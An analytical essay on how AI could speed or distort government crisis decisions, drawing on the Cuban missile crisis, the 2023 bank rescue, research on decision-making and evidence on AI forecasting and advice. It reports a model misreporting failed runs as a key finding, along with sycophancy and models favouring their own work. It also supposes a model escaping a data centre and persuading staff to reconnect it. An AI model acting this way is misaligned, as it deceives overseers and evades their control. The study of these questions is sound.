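As in the Cuban missile crisis, officials changed course. On Friday the FDIC promised customers only their insured money, up to $250,000 each, by Monday and part of the rest within a week. More than 90% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, which might have left many companies unable to pay their staff. By Sunday the FDIC had not found an acceptable buyer, and customers were leaving other banks.

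A 1991 law also allowed officials to protect every depositor if two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the treasury secretary, after consulting the president, agreed that the usual procedure would endanger the financial system. Unlike the bank rescue of 2008, this did not require Congress to pass a new law. The Federal Reserve also began offering banks loans on generous terms. Because banks mostly close at weekends, officials had a little over two days in which the run could not get much worse.

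Most banks survived, although another large bank, First Republic, failed on 1 May. Critics objected that the rescue would encourage big depositors to be careless about where they put their money. In April the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision and concluded that its staff had known of serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank and had not acted forcefully enough. Officials responded well that weekend, but only after years of slowness, and their response is well regarded partly because of how things turned out.

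The plans of 1914 and 2023 differed mainly in what they committed people to. Once the German army was moving, stopping it halfway would have left the country exposed, so the plan became harder to abandon every day. The 2023 bank guarantee put other people's money at risk, but several separate bodies had to agree to it, and nobody was trying to defeat it. A government preparing for an AI crisis would do better to write plans like the bank guarantee, though unlike in 2023, it might well face an opponent.

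### Process, time pressure and outcomes

A few famous cases cannot settle whether careful deliberation leads to better results, because people tend to remember a decision as careful if it worked. Political scientists and psychologists have therefore compared larger sets of crises.

The best-known comparison is by Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*. One of them, the psychologist Irving Janis, had made the word groupthink famous for what happens when a close group values agreement over criticism. They took 19 crises that American presidents had handled since the Second World War and checked each for seven symptoms of poor process:

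- considering too few alternatives
- leaving the objectives unclear
- ignoring the risks of the favoured option
- searching too little for information
- reading the information with a bias
- never returning to options rejected early
- failing to plan for things going wrong

Outside experts separately rated how each crisis affected American interests and international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to have worse outcomes on both measures.

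In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) re-examined the Cuban crisis, the best-documented case in the study by Herek and colleagues. He argued that new evidence made their sources look incomplete, and he questioned both their conclusions and their criteria for judging the decision process. Herek and colleagues rejected his criticism in a reply. One misread case out of 19 would not overturn the pattern, but if the best-known crisis was hard to score correctly, the other 18 may contain similar mistakes. The problems with *Thirteen Days* also show how insiders can make a process look better than it was.

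Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, traced the poor process in the same 19 crises to leadership style, customary procedures and patterns of group behaviour. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied another 31 decisions, made from 1975 to 1993, and had 21 foreign policy experts judge the outcomes. They grouped time constraints with stress and other situational features, which together made very little difference to the outcomes or to how well officials handled information. Group structure and information handling both had significant effects.

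Other researchers found much the same. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews two sets of historical cases, one of eight decisions and the other of ten. In both sets, time pressure and other features of the situation did not predict groupthink.

These results are evidence against the idea that a deadline of days must produce a bad decision, but weaker evidence that time does not matter. With only 31 cases and several groups of variables, a moderate effect of time pressure could easily go undetected. The studies also could not show what happens when leaders have only hours, unless enough of the cases were that fast. George's survey of research on stress suggests that performance often improves under moderate pressure and falls under severe pressure, so a comparison that mixed the two could find little overall effect.

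The Cuban crisis suggests that time mattered. Esser says the psychologist Clark McCauley divided it into two decisions. The group quickly agreed on a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink, and then spent days choosing carefully among the forms it could take. The people were mostly the same, and McCauley found six of eight suspected causes of groupthink in the quick decision and five in the slow one. This is only one comparison, and the second question may have been easier to discuss once the first had an answer.

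Leaders can change how a group deliberates even when they cannot move the deadline. In several laboratory experiments that Esser reviews, groups whose leaders promoted their own solution considered fewer alternatives or used less of the available information, though in one study such groups considered more alternatives. Kennedy told everyone on the first morning what he expected to do, but his advisers had several more days to disagree. George and colleagues, who praised him for keeping his own views from influencing his advisers, were writing before historians could hear the tapes.

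### What a faster analyst could have supplied

An AI system could have given Kennedy, on the first morning, some of what he got from those six days. It could have listed a blockade as a separate option, compared ways to enforce it and estimated casualties. But some of the important information was available early and had little effect at first. At the first meeting one adviser, probably General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that an air strike would never be fully effective. Kennedy still expected to order one. The same point carried more weight on Sunday, after his advisers had argued about what the Soviet Union might do with the missiles that survived.

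Dissent would be harder to speed up. A language model could have offered the Pearl Harbor comparison to everyone in the room within seconds, but Ball made it on the first day and Robert Kennedy did not adopt it until the third. Hearing the objection repeatedly might have persuaded him sooner, or he might have needed a night or two to stop being angry. Who raised the objection probably mattered too. Thompson had dealt with Khrushchev in person, and would share responsibility for the result if the president took his advice. An AI adviser has nothing comparable at stake, so leaders may dismiss its objections more easily, even good ones.

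No analyst could have told Kennedy on 16 October what Khrushchev would accept, because Khrushchev did not yet know. Morgan recounts that Khrushchev sent his first offer, then read a newspaper column suggesting a swap for the missiles in Turkey and added that demand. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane on 27 October against Khrushchev's wishes, so even someone who knew his intentions perfectly would not have predicted it. Kennedy learned the terms of a possible deal by applying pressure, waiting for letters and sending his brother to talk to the Soviet ambassador. Faster analysis could have helped him interpret the replies, but he would still have had to wait for Khrushchev to write them.

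If events moved ten times as fast, Kennedy's six days would shrink to about 15 hours, well within the period when he distrusted his own judgment. AI might do a week's paperwork in that time, but his advisers would still have only those hours to change their minds, unless they could slow the other side down.

Officials in an AI crisis would also know less than Kennedy did. He faced a familiar type of weapon and a government he had negotiated with before. The bank regulators of 2023 already had a law designed for their problem. Officials facing a model that may have escaped might have no agreed procedure, few experts with relevant experience and nobody to negotiate with.

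Officials could still copy the way Kennedy chose his first step. He liked the blockade partly because it left him free to do more if it failed. Disconnecting a data centre from outside networks would likewise leave officials free to cut the power later, though it would do nothing about copies of the model already abroad. But they would find it much harder than Kennedy did to tell how long they had. Photographs showed him how close the missiles in Cuba were to being ready, while a disconnected model might sit idle or might use the time to persuade someone at the site to reconnect it.

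## Which steps of a government decision AI can speed up

During Kennedy's six days in October 1962, analysts studied photographs, staff drew up military plans, advisers argued and the president made up his mind. AI would have shortened some of this work a great deal and some of it hardly at all. How much time a government can save depends on how much of its decision cycle (the steps from noticing a problem to acting on it and checking the result) consists of work that AI can do.

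| Step | What AI does now | What it could do | What must still wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Flags unusual reports, images and network traffic | Watch far more sources and recognise a problem on its first day | An event that leaves a trace, and a person willing to pass on bad news |
| Fact-gathering | Searches and summarises documents in minutes | Compare thousands of conflicting reports | Facts that nobody has recorded yet, such as the result of an inspection |
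| Forecasting | Matches top human forecasters on standard questions | Estimate what each option would change | Opponents who have not yet decided what to do |
| Drafting options | Writes memos, orders and bills, with mistakes that people must fix | Work out dozens of options in detail | Leaders deciding what they want, and people checking the drafts |
| Consultation | Summarises and translates comments | Run large public consultations | Allies, agencies and opponents forming their own views |
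| Authorisation | Prepares the paperwork | Find missing legal steps in advance | A signature, a vote or a notice period |
| Execution | Writes software and carries out tasks on computers | Run most of a digital operation | Ships, factories, inspectors and other people's cooperation |
| Review | Compares results with the plan | Monitor effects continuously | The effects themselves |

The steps overlap, and officials often go back to an earlier one. Most steps include both fast and slow work. In 1962, two days passed between the spy plane's flight over Cuba and Kennedy's first briefing, and software that recognised missiles in photographs could have saved most of that time. But the missiles had already been on the island for weeks when the plane flew over. The speed of execution varies even more. A network operator can block an address within seconds of an order, but inspectors need time to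 travel to every large data centre.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The formula that bears his name applies to any process whose steps follow one another:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated work, and s is how many times faster that work becomes.

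Suppose a decision takes 13 days, and staff work such as research and drafting fills 60% of that time. These figures are invented, and the real share would vary from case to case. Staff work then takes 7.8 days and everything else takes 5.2. If AI does the staff work 20 times faster, that part takes about nine hours and the whole decision takes about 5.6 days, which is 2.3 times as fast as before. Even if the staff work were instant, the decision would still take 5.2 days.

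After that twentyfold gain, better models could save little more time. Making the staff work instantaneous would save another nine hours, while halving the time for everything else would save 2.6 days. A government that already uses AI for analysis would therefore save more time by settling in advance who has to agree, as the American law behind the 2023 bank guarantee did.

If a takeoff made events move ten times faster, the government could keep up only if AI could instantly do the work that takes up at least 90% of its decision time. A process with 5.2 days of meetings, votes and waiting would fall behind however good its analysts were.

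The formula is inexact because it ignores overlap between steps and changes in the amount of work. If staff draft an order while ministers consult allies, and the consultation takes longer, faster drafting saves no time. Officials may also use the extra speed to study ten options in the time they used to spend on two, which may make the decision better but not faster.

### Why checking belongs to the slow part

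AI can produce staff work faster, but people can't read any faster to check it, and a model that writes more gives them more to read. If checking took a quarter of the time the staff work took before AI, it would add almost two days to the example, bringing the total to about 7.5 days.

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested how much checking is necessary by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks included writing short research reports, studying data centres and designing experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, with one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call that score "still a failed task", because a person has to find and fix each mistake.

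Some of the mistakes would be hard to find. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An official who read only the conclusion would have no reason to doubt it.

In November Epoch tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its own index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard on any task. On research tasks the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A second AI system can still do useful checks, such as confirming that a cited document exists, but these results are a reason not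 to let models give final approval to their own briefings.

Epoch's results probably understate how much AI could help a government, because officials would work alongside the model and correct it as they went. Officials can also check some work less. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. AI can speed up work like this, where a model is reliable and mistakes are easy to see. For other work, how much checking is worth the delay depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

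Factual claims need checking partly because models often guess. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer when they don't have the correct one. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The rate leaves out questions the models answered correctly, so it does not mean that most of their answers are wrong, and only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra on factual accuracy. In a crisis without precedent, officials would ask more questions than usual that models can't answer correctly.

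Updates can also make an AI adviser worse. On one test in the company's coding index, Sol scored 14 points lower than the version it replaced because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A government that had carefully tested one version would still have to test the next.

### Forecasting, and the questions governments need to ask

Forecasting is the step where AI has come closest to replacing experts. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, set the human standard. Hiring a team of them takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). An AI superforecaster is usually a frontier model plus a program that guides it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) found that using one was much like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive.

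By July 2026, several AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's test, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One also ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about unusual events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving AI with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges the same problem.

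A live contest gave a similar result, though. In summer 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters were still human. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so a government would do better to pick a few good systems than to average many.

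Some sceptics have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville, who has worked with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, when bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, de Neufville (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026) thought the models were close to being competitive with them.

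Most of these questions are about what will happen, but a head of government deciding whether to cut a data centre's power needs to know what will happen if the power goes off and if it stays on. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions like these about a year ago, and it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had since improved but was still behind top superforecasters.

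Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Governments would mostly cut the power when they already had strong evidence that a model was escaping, so a forecaster could be right that copies are more likely to turn up abroad if the government cuts the power, even though cutting it does nothing to spread them. The government needs a causal forecast, which isolates the difference its own action would make. AI might get closer to one by forecasting thousands of combinations of circumstances, far more than people could. This is hard to test because nobody can rerun history with a different decision. The institute is testing the approach on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one thing.

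Forecasters of both kinds have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, before the end of the year, and it had solved one by November. In a takeoff, governments would mostly ask causal questions about AI progress, so the high scores on standard questions are weak evidence that the forecasts they need would be accurate. Recommending a course of action is a further step beyond forecasting, and language models show biases of their own when they give advice in simulated crises.

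### What trusted advice might have changed during COVID-19

Carl Shulman has made perhaps the most detailed case for AI advisers, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He describes how the COVID-19 pandemic might have gone if officials at every stage had had capable, honest AI advice and trusted it.

He thinks spending $100 billion a year on prevention before COVID-19 would have been worth it, given the yearly chance of a pandemic and the $10 trillion or more that this one cost. Better monitoring might have identified the virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan. Local officials there may have played down the outbreak to protect their careers. With AI advice, leaders in Beijing could have pieced together what was happening from scattered reports, and a local official could have raised the alarm and pointed to the AI's advice if anyone blamed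 him.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed a faulty COVID-19 test and kept others from using their own. Shulman thinks a trusted adviser could have shown the president how the testing failure threatened his re-election and persuaded him to overrule the agency. The government also paid to mass-produce vaccines before trials had finished, and Shulman argues that spending at least ten times as much would have been justified. He would also have run challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, to get vaccines out months earlier. An AI adviser could have listed in advance the rules and committees that would delay such trials, including committees that would not work through a weekend to decide three days sooner.

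Little of this depends on faster analysis. The officials in Shulman's story lose time mostly because they fear blame or can't see where a plan has stalled. If he is right, trusted advice would shorten the slow part of a decision too, and the decision in the earlier example could take less than 5.2 days.

Shulman tells this story with hindsight, since he already knows which vaccines worked. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments, however intelligent the adviser. Shulman replies that some people predict such things better than others. In 2020, he says, the people who best understood vaccines were more likely to think that a fast one was possible, but politicians could not easily tell whom to believe. His answer is good for vaccines, where expertise already existed, but weaker for a takeoff, where there may be no experts for the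 AI to side with. Many of the improvements he describes would also have taken months or years, so a government with only days could use only a few.

### The case for building the tools early

Shulman expects that AI will eventually give very good advice whatever anyone does now. He worries that leaders will need it earlier, for decisions about AI itself, and will not know whether they can trust it. Lukas Finnveden develops the argument in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from mistakes that powerful people would avoid if they saw the danger clearly. His estimate of that risk would fall by more than half if people had well-calibrated beliefs about it.

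AI companies may not produce good advisers in time if left to themselves. Developers get quick feedback when they train models to write code, because a program either runs or fails. It can take years to learn whether a policy was wise. Finnveden expects this to make technical skill easier to improve than judgment. Epoch's results fit this, because the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. If the gap persists, AI could be able to drive a takeoff before it can help much in managing one.

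Finnveden wants to show governments and AI companies early on what good AI advice can do, so they start investing in it. He also suspects that people will support a truth-seeking tool more readily before they learn which of their beliefs it contradicts. He would give companies, governments and opposition parties access at about the same time so they can check one another.

The main objection to special tools is that they quickly become outdated. Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so an ordinary chatbot might soon be as good as a forecaster that a government built for itself. Finnveden therefore favours work that more computing power would not make redundant, such as experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when they can't easily verify the answer. Officials' experience of working with AI should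 also remain useful when the model changes.

### Whether leaders would trust the advice and use it well

Shulman acknowledges that someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI has reason to doubt an answer that favours OpenAI. Governments would normally face this problem in a takeoff, because the best AI advisers would come from the companies whose models they were considering stopping.

Shulman suggests that leaders could rely on systems that their own allies had built or audited. But loyalists could easily build a sycophantic adviser, and the opposition would have no reason to believe it. Shulman also expects AI advice to shield politicians from blame for controversial decisions, but this works only if the public trusts the same system. Finnveden offers a better way to build that trust, suggesting that groups with different politics could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see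 whether the systems agree. They would have to do this before a crisis, and agreement would be weaker evidence if all the systems were versions of the same few frontier models.

The assumption about motives is weaker. In Shulman's best example, the leader's interest matched the public's. Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, so an AI system trying only to get him re-elected would have recommended faster trials. Wiblin asks whether Trump's opponents might have asked their own advisers how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman answers that most people would be appalled by such sabotage, and that AI could help voters work out who was to blame. He adds that if even 5% of voters took that information seriously, they could swing elections.

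This might restrain politicians over a whole term, but in a crisis that lasts days, a leader can act long before voters can judge, and can ask the same AI how to hide a mistake or weaken a rival. Shulman also worries that authoritarian governments will train AI to strengthen loyalty and end up believing their own propaganda, though his best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding overall. Elected leaders would have more reason to use the advice well if they knew the opposition could later read their questions and the AI's answers.

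## How briefings and lists of options steer the leader who chooses

An option menu, the short list of courses of action that advisers give a leader, can steer a decision even when everything in it is true and nobody means to mislead. Kennedy's first list of choices in the Cuban missile crisis, for example, included a blockade only as an addition to bombing.

Leaving an option out is the simplest way to steer a leader's choice, and the hardest for the leader to notice, because nothing in the briefing shows that the option is missing. Adding an option can also steer the choice.

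### How one more option can change the choice

Suppose again that a head of government must decide what to do about a model that seems to be copying itself out of a data centre. Advisers could draw on four options, with invented figures:

| Option | Chance of stopping the copying | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the site from outside networks | 70% | $1 billion |
| Cut power to the site at once | 90% | $3 billion |
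| Cut power to the site in stages | 80% | $3 billion |
| Cut power to every data centre in the country | 95% | $40 billion |

If the menu lists only disconnecting the site and cutting its power immediately, the choice is hard because disconnecting is cheaper but cutting the power is more likely to work. A drafter who wants the power cut can add a decoy, an option that is plainly worse than the favoured one. For example, cutting the power in stages costs as much as cutting it immediately and is less likely to work, so listing it makes the immediate cut look like good value. Alternatively, the drafter can add the nationwide shutdown, which makes cutting power to one site look like the moderate option between two extremes.

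Neither addition changes the merits of the original two options. If stopping the copying is worth V billion dollars, the expected net benefit is 0.7V − 1 for disconnecting the site and 0.9V − 3 for cutting its power, so cutting the power is better if V is more than 10. A leader who settles on a rough value for V before reading the list will rank those two options the same way whatever else it includes. The nationwide shutdown is best only if V is more than 740. Most leaders would never put V that high, but one who feared that the model could seize control of the country might. That leader would then choose an option that the drafter had added only for contrast.

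The drafter also chooses the baseline. If the drafter treats normal operation as the baseline, anyone who wants to cut the power has to justify it. If the drafter instead writes that engineers will cut the power at noon unless somebody objects, anyone who wants to leave it on has to justify that.

The wording of a briefing can also affect which option a leader chooses. A 70% chance of stopping the copying is also a 30% chance that copies escape, and people tend to take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. IGC's *Focusing behavioural economics on development professionals* describes how World Bank staff answered two versions of the same policy choice. When the wording described gains, 75% chose the certain outcome over the gamble, but only 34% did when it described losses.

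### The "Option C" device and the killing of Soleimani

Officials were using these techniques long before AI. *The Irony of Vietnam* (Gelb and Betts, 1979) describes policy papers "loaded with false options" during the Vietnam War. The papers offered humiliating defeat, total war and a middle course that the drafters expected the president to take. Officials called the middle course "Option B" or "Option C", and it usually meant somewhat more troops or money. The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) argues that a government can make an enormous commitment this way without noticing, because every step looks like the only reasonable one.

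Gelb and Betts, however, did not think the papers had fooled anyone at the top. They thought the presidents who escalated the war knew the risks and were clear about their aims. The middle option was useful partly because both hawks and doves in the government could accept it.

Leaders can also learn to recognise when advisers place the option they prefer between two extremes. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal asked President Barack Obama for 40,000 more troops in Afghanistan, and presented the request between options of about 10,000 and 85,000. Earlier that year, when another adviser presented a similar set of options, everyone in the room reportedly recognised it as a stunt. But if the White House responds by cutting every request in half, officials who think they need 50,000 troops will ask for 100,000. The National Interest describes this as a worse problem than the original tactic,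 because the leader no longer knows what the advisers really recommend.

A leader may also choose an extreme option that advisers expected to be rejected. In December 2019 a militia backed by Iran killed an American contractor in Iraq, and Pentagon officials gave President Donald Trump a list of possible responses. The most extreme was to kill Qassem Soleimani, the general who led Iran's elite Quds Force. According to a New York Times report that Firstpost reprinted, the officials did not think Trump would choose it, and the Pentagon had often offered presidents improbable options to make others seem more acceptable. Trump rejected that option on 28 December and approved airstrikes on the militia instead. A few days later, angry at television reports of an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad, he ordered the killing. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Officials Stunned by Trump's Order on Soleimani*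 relays the same account.

Five current and former senior officials gave NBC News a different account. They said that Trump had authorised killing Soleimani seven months earlier, provided that Iranian aggression killed an American and that he gave final approval. Defence Secretary Mark Esper presented the arguments on both sides but made clear that he was in favour. Military leaders later showed Trump estimates that killing Soleimani at Baghdad's airport late at night risked fewer casualties than the other options. On this account, the killing was a serious proposal, and the way officials presented the options steered Trump towards it.

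Both stories could be partly true, because Esper may have wanted an option that some commanders regarded as padding. Both also rely on anonymous officials, who had reasons afterwards to defend the decision or distance themselves from it. *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* (Friend, Karlin and Schulman, 2020) accepts that the option was there for contrast. All three writers had worked on such lists of options in government, and they warn that throwaway options usually get much less planning than the one the drafters prefer, so a leader who picks a throwaway acts with little preparation. Their rule that every option should be a real one makes sense whichever account is right.

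Some presidents have rejected the whole list of options their advisers gave them. In 1965, according to a post on the political science site Good Authority, Lyndon Johnson kept pressing his advisers for stronger action in the Dominican Republic than they were proposing. Kennedy repeatedly objected to conventional war plans for Vietnam and pushed officials to develop a counterinsurgency option. Advisers also try to guess what a president wants before writing, so the options partly reflect the president's own views. But presidents rarely have time to push for new options, and they would have even less with a deadline of days.

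### How AI changes wording and doubt

Wording can sway an AI system that drafts a leader's briefing. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about high-stakes decisions in health, finance, careers and consumer law. They described the same odds as either a chance of success or a chance of failure, and asked seven models to answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed with the wording in 32% of cases. In the most common change, a model was uncertain when it read the chance of success and answered no when it read the chance of failure. Answers flipped between yes and no in fewer than 1% of cases.

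An official who asks about a 30% chance that copies escape might therefore get firmer advice against an option than a colleague who asks about a 70% chance of stopping them. The rate ranged from 22% to 63% across the seven models, all of which are older than the best ones of late 2026, so current models may do better. Putting the probabilities into one standard form is a simple remedy. It cut changes from 34% to under 7% when Zhang and colleagues tested it on three of the models.

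AI can remove doubt from a text when it summarises. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Even when asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed how certain it sounded in 38% to 64% of cases. Most were one and a half to two times as likely to make a sentence sound more certain as to make it sound less certain. In one example, a report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

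Repeated rewriting can make this worse. One Claude model raised the certainty of 20% of medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A warning that a model may have escaped could easily pass through five summaries on its way from a technical agency to a head of government. People exaggerate too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which the media exaggerated around 30% of scientific findings. Their own measurements are rough, because human judges often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain, and several of the models were small and cheap.

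Telling a model to be careful may not help. Belem and colleagues found that instructions reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. But in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), summaries were about twice as likely to contain overly general conclusions when the prompt asked for accuracy. Analysts could avoid some of this distortion by stating their confidence as a number and having it copied unchanged into every later version.

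Simpler language may also make an action more appealing. In one experiment, 274 American undergraduates read about a military operation that might kill civilians. Some read it only in military jargon, and others also read an AI translation into plain language. Students with the translation rated military action a little under half a standard deviation more desirable, though they did not understand the scenario measurably better. Describing the odds as a 50% chance of success instead of a 50% chance of failure raised the ratings by about a third of a standard deviation. Neither change affected whether students chose to take military action. The students with the translation had read the text twice, which might explain some of the difference.

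### How AI advice changes people's choices

AI advice might also protect people from a slanted menu. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that began inside the British government, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares people who had no AI with people who could open a chatbot if they wished, people who had to consult it before answering, and people who had to consult a version that asked them questions instead of giving answers. Each scenario tested a well-known bias, and the chatbot's effect depended on which one:

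| Bias | What the researchers varied | Effect without AI | Effect when people had to consult the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy effect | Whether a magazine also offered print alone at the price of print plus online | Share choosing the cheap online subscription fell by 10 points | Fell by 30 points |
| Sunk cost | Whether a club had already paid $300 or $30 for the worse of two meeting rooms | 29 points more kept the room | 16 points more |
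| Outcome bias | Whether a taxi driver had bad luck on the more reliable route | 32 points more switched to the worse route | 10 points more |
| Anchoring | Whether people saw 50,000 or 100 before guessing daily births in the United States | Median guess rose by about 24,000 | Rose by about 2,000 |

In the decoy scenario, the chatbot correctly explained that the print-only offer pushes people towards the bundle, but still recommended the bundle as the most logical choice. An AI adviser could make the same mistake with the staged power cut. The chatbot version that only asked questions did not significantly reduce any of the four biases, and people who had used a chatbot did no better on later questions they answered without it.

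The results are less certain than they look because many people dropped out when they had to use the chatbot. About 94% of those without AI finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult it. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the dropouts could have made some effects look much larger than they were, or even reversed them.

Another worry is that a sycophantic AI system will push leaders further in the direction they already lean. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing savings or judging a policy that raises both incomes and prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

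The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since on average 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people less close together than the original chatbot did, but it did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot.

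Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learned from the advice and discounted the flattery they had come to expect. Choices moved closer when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments, and accuracy improved slightly on questions with a right answer. This is good evidence that ordinary sycophancy does less harm than many people fear. It is less reassuring about an adviser built by a leader's loyalists, which might flatter more than the leader expects. Participants also became more confident in their decisions, including on matters of preference, where nobody could tell whether the decisions had improved.

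A chatbot that favours one option can do more damage. In an online experiment, people chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*). A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund cut it by almost 30. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome did not weaken its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive to steer people were significantly less effective.

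Advice does not always change what people do, however. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) asked participants how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. They preferred ChatGPT's advice to another person's, but neither changed how much they gave. Perhaps most people already know how generous they want to be, though Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral questions and others.

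### Whether leaders respond as volunteers do

Most of these participants were members of the public making small decisions online. Experiments with politicians give little support to the idea that a head of government would judge better because of greater experience, higher stakes and a staff who can object.

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone to common biases as citizens were. They were more likely than citizens to stick with whatever policy the researchers presented as the status quo, and to keep spending on a programme because it had already cost a lot. The researchers gave the spending task to 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* reports that wording a choice in terms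 of gains or losses affected Canadian members of parliament more than it affected 515 Canadian citizens.

The officials who write briefings have similar weaknesses. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested staff of the World Bank and Britain's development ministry. Wording affected their decisions, but the most striking bias was their tendency to read evidence in line with their political views.

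The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared how elites and the public responded to 162 experimental treatments and found a significant difference in only 12%. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the basic result but found that most of the treatments had barely affected anyone. Among the 28 that clearly affected the public, elites responded differently in 43%. So results from volunteers are a reasonable first guess about how leaders will respond, but a poor guide to the size of the effect.

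Much less is known about leaders who use AI advice. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) is a trial, registered in June, that gives government officials in Sri Lanka an AI tool for finding research. In a randomised trial using real past cases, examiners rated an AI fact-finding system highly, but it did not improve the quality or efficiency of their work. Neither trial resembles a crisis. The evidence that wording and baselines would sway senior officials is fairly strong, but the evidence on whether an AI adviser would correct or worsen this will remain weak until someone runs realistic exercises with such officials.

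### When one system drafts for everyone

Human drafters usually work for one department each and have different interests, but a single AI system could write for every department. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points to evidence from Lithuania that ministers already use chatbots to structure their ideas. If every ministry asked the same model what to do about the data centre, all of them might overlook the same option, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Any leaning the model had towards or against escalation would also reach every ministry at once.

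A language model can leave an option off a leader's list without anyone having intended it. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), a marketing study, calls language models "emergent choice architects" because they build a short list of products that no person selected. A shop manager can explain why a brand is missing from a shelf, but there may be nobody who can tell a leader why a model left out an option.

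Using several models would bring back some variety. Tech Policy Press' *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* describes a test in which several models read the same policy document using the same detailed checklist. ChatGPT and Claude found cybersecurity safeguards and audit mechanisms in it, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control document. Such differences are inconvenient in routine work, but in a crisis they could alert officials to something one model had missed.

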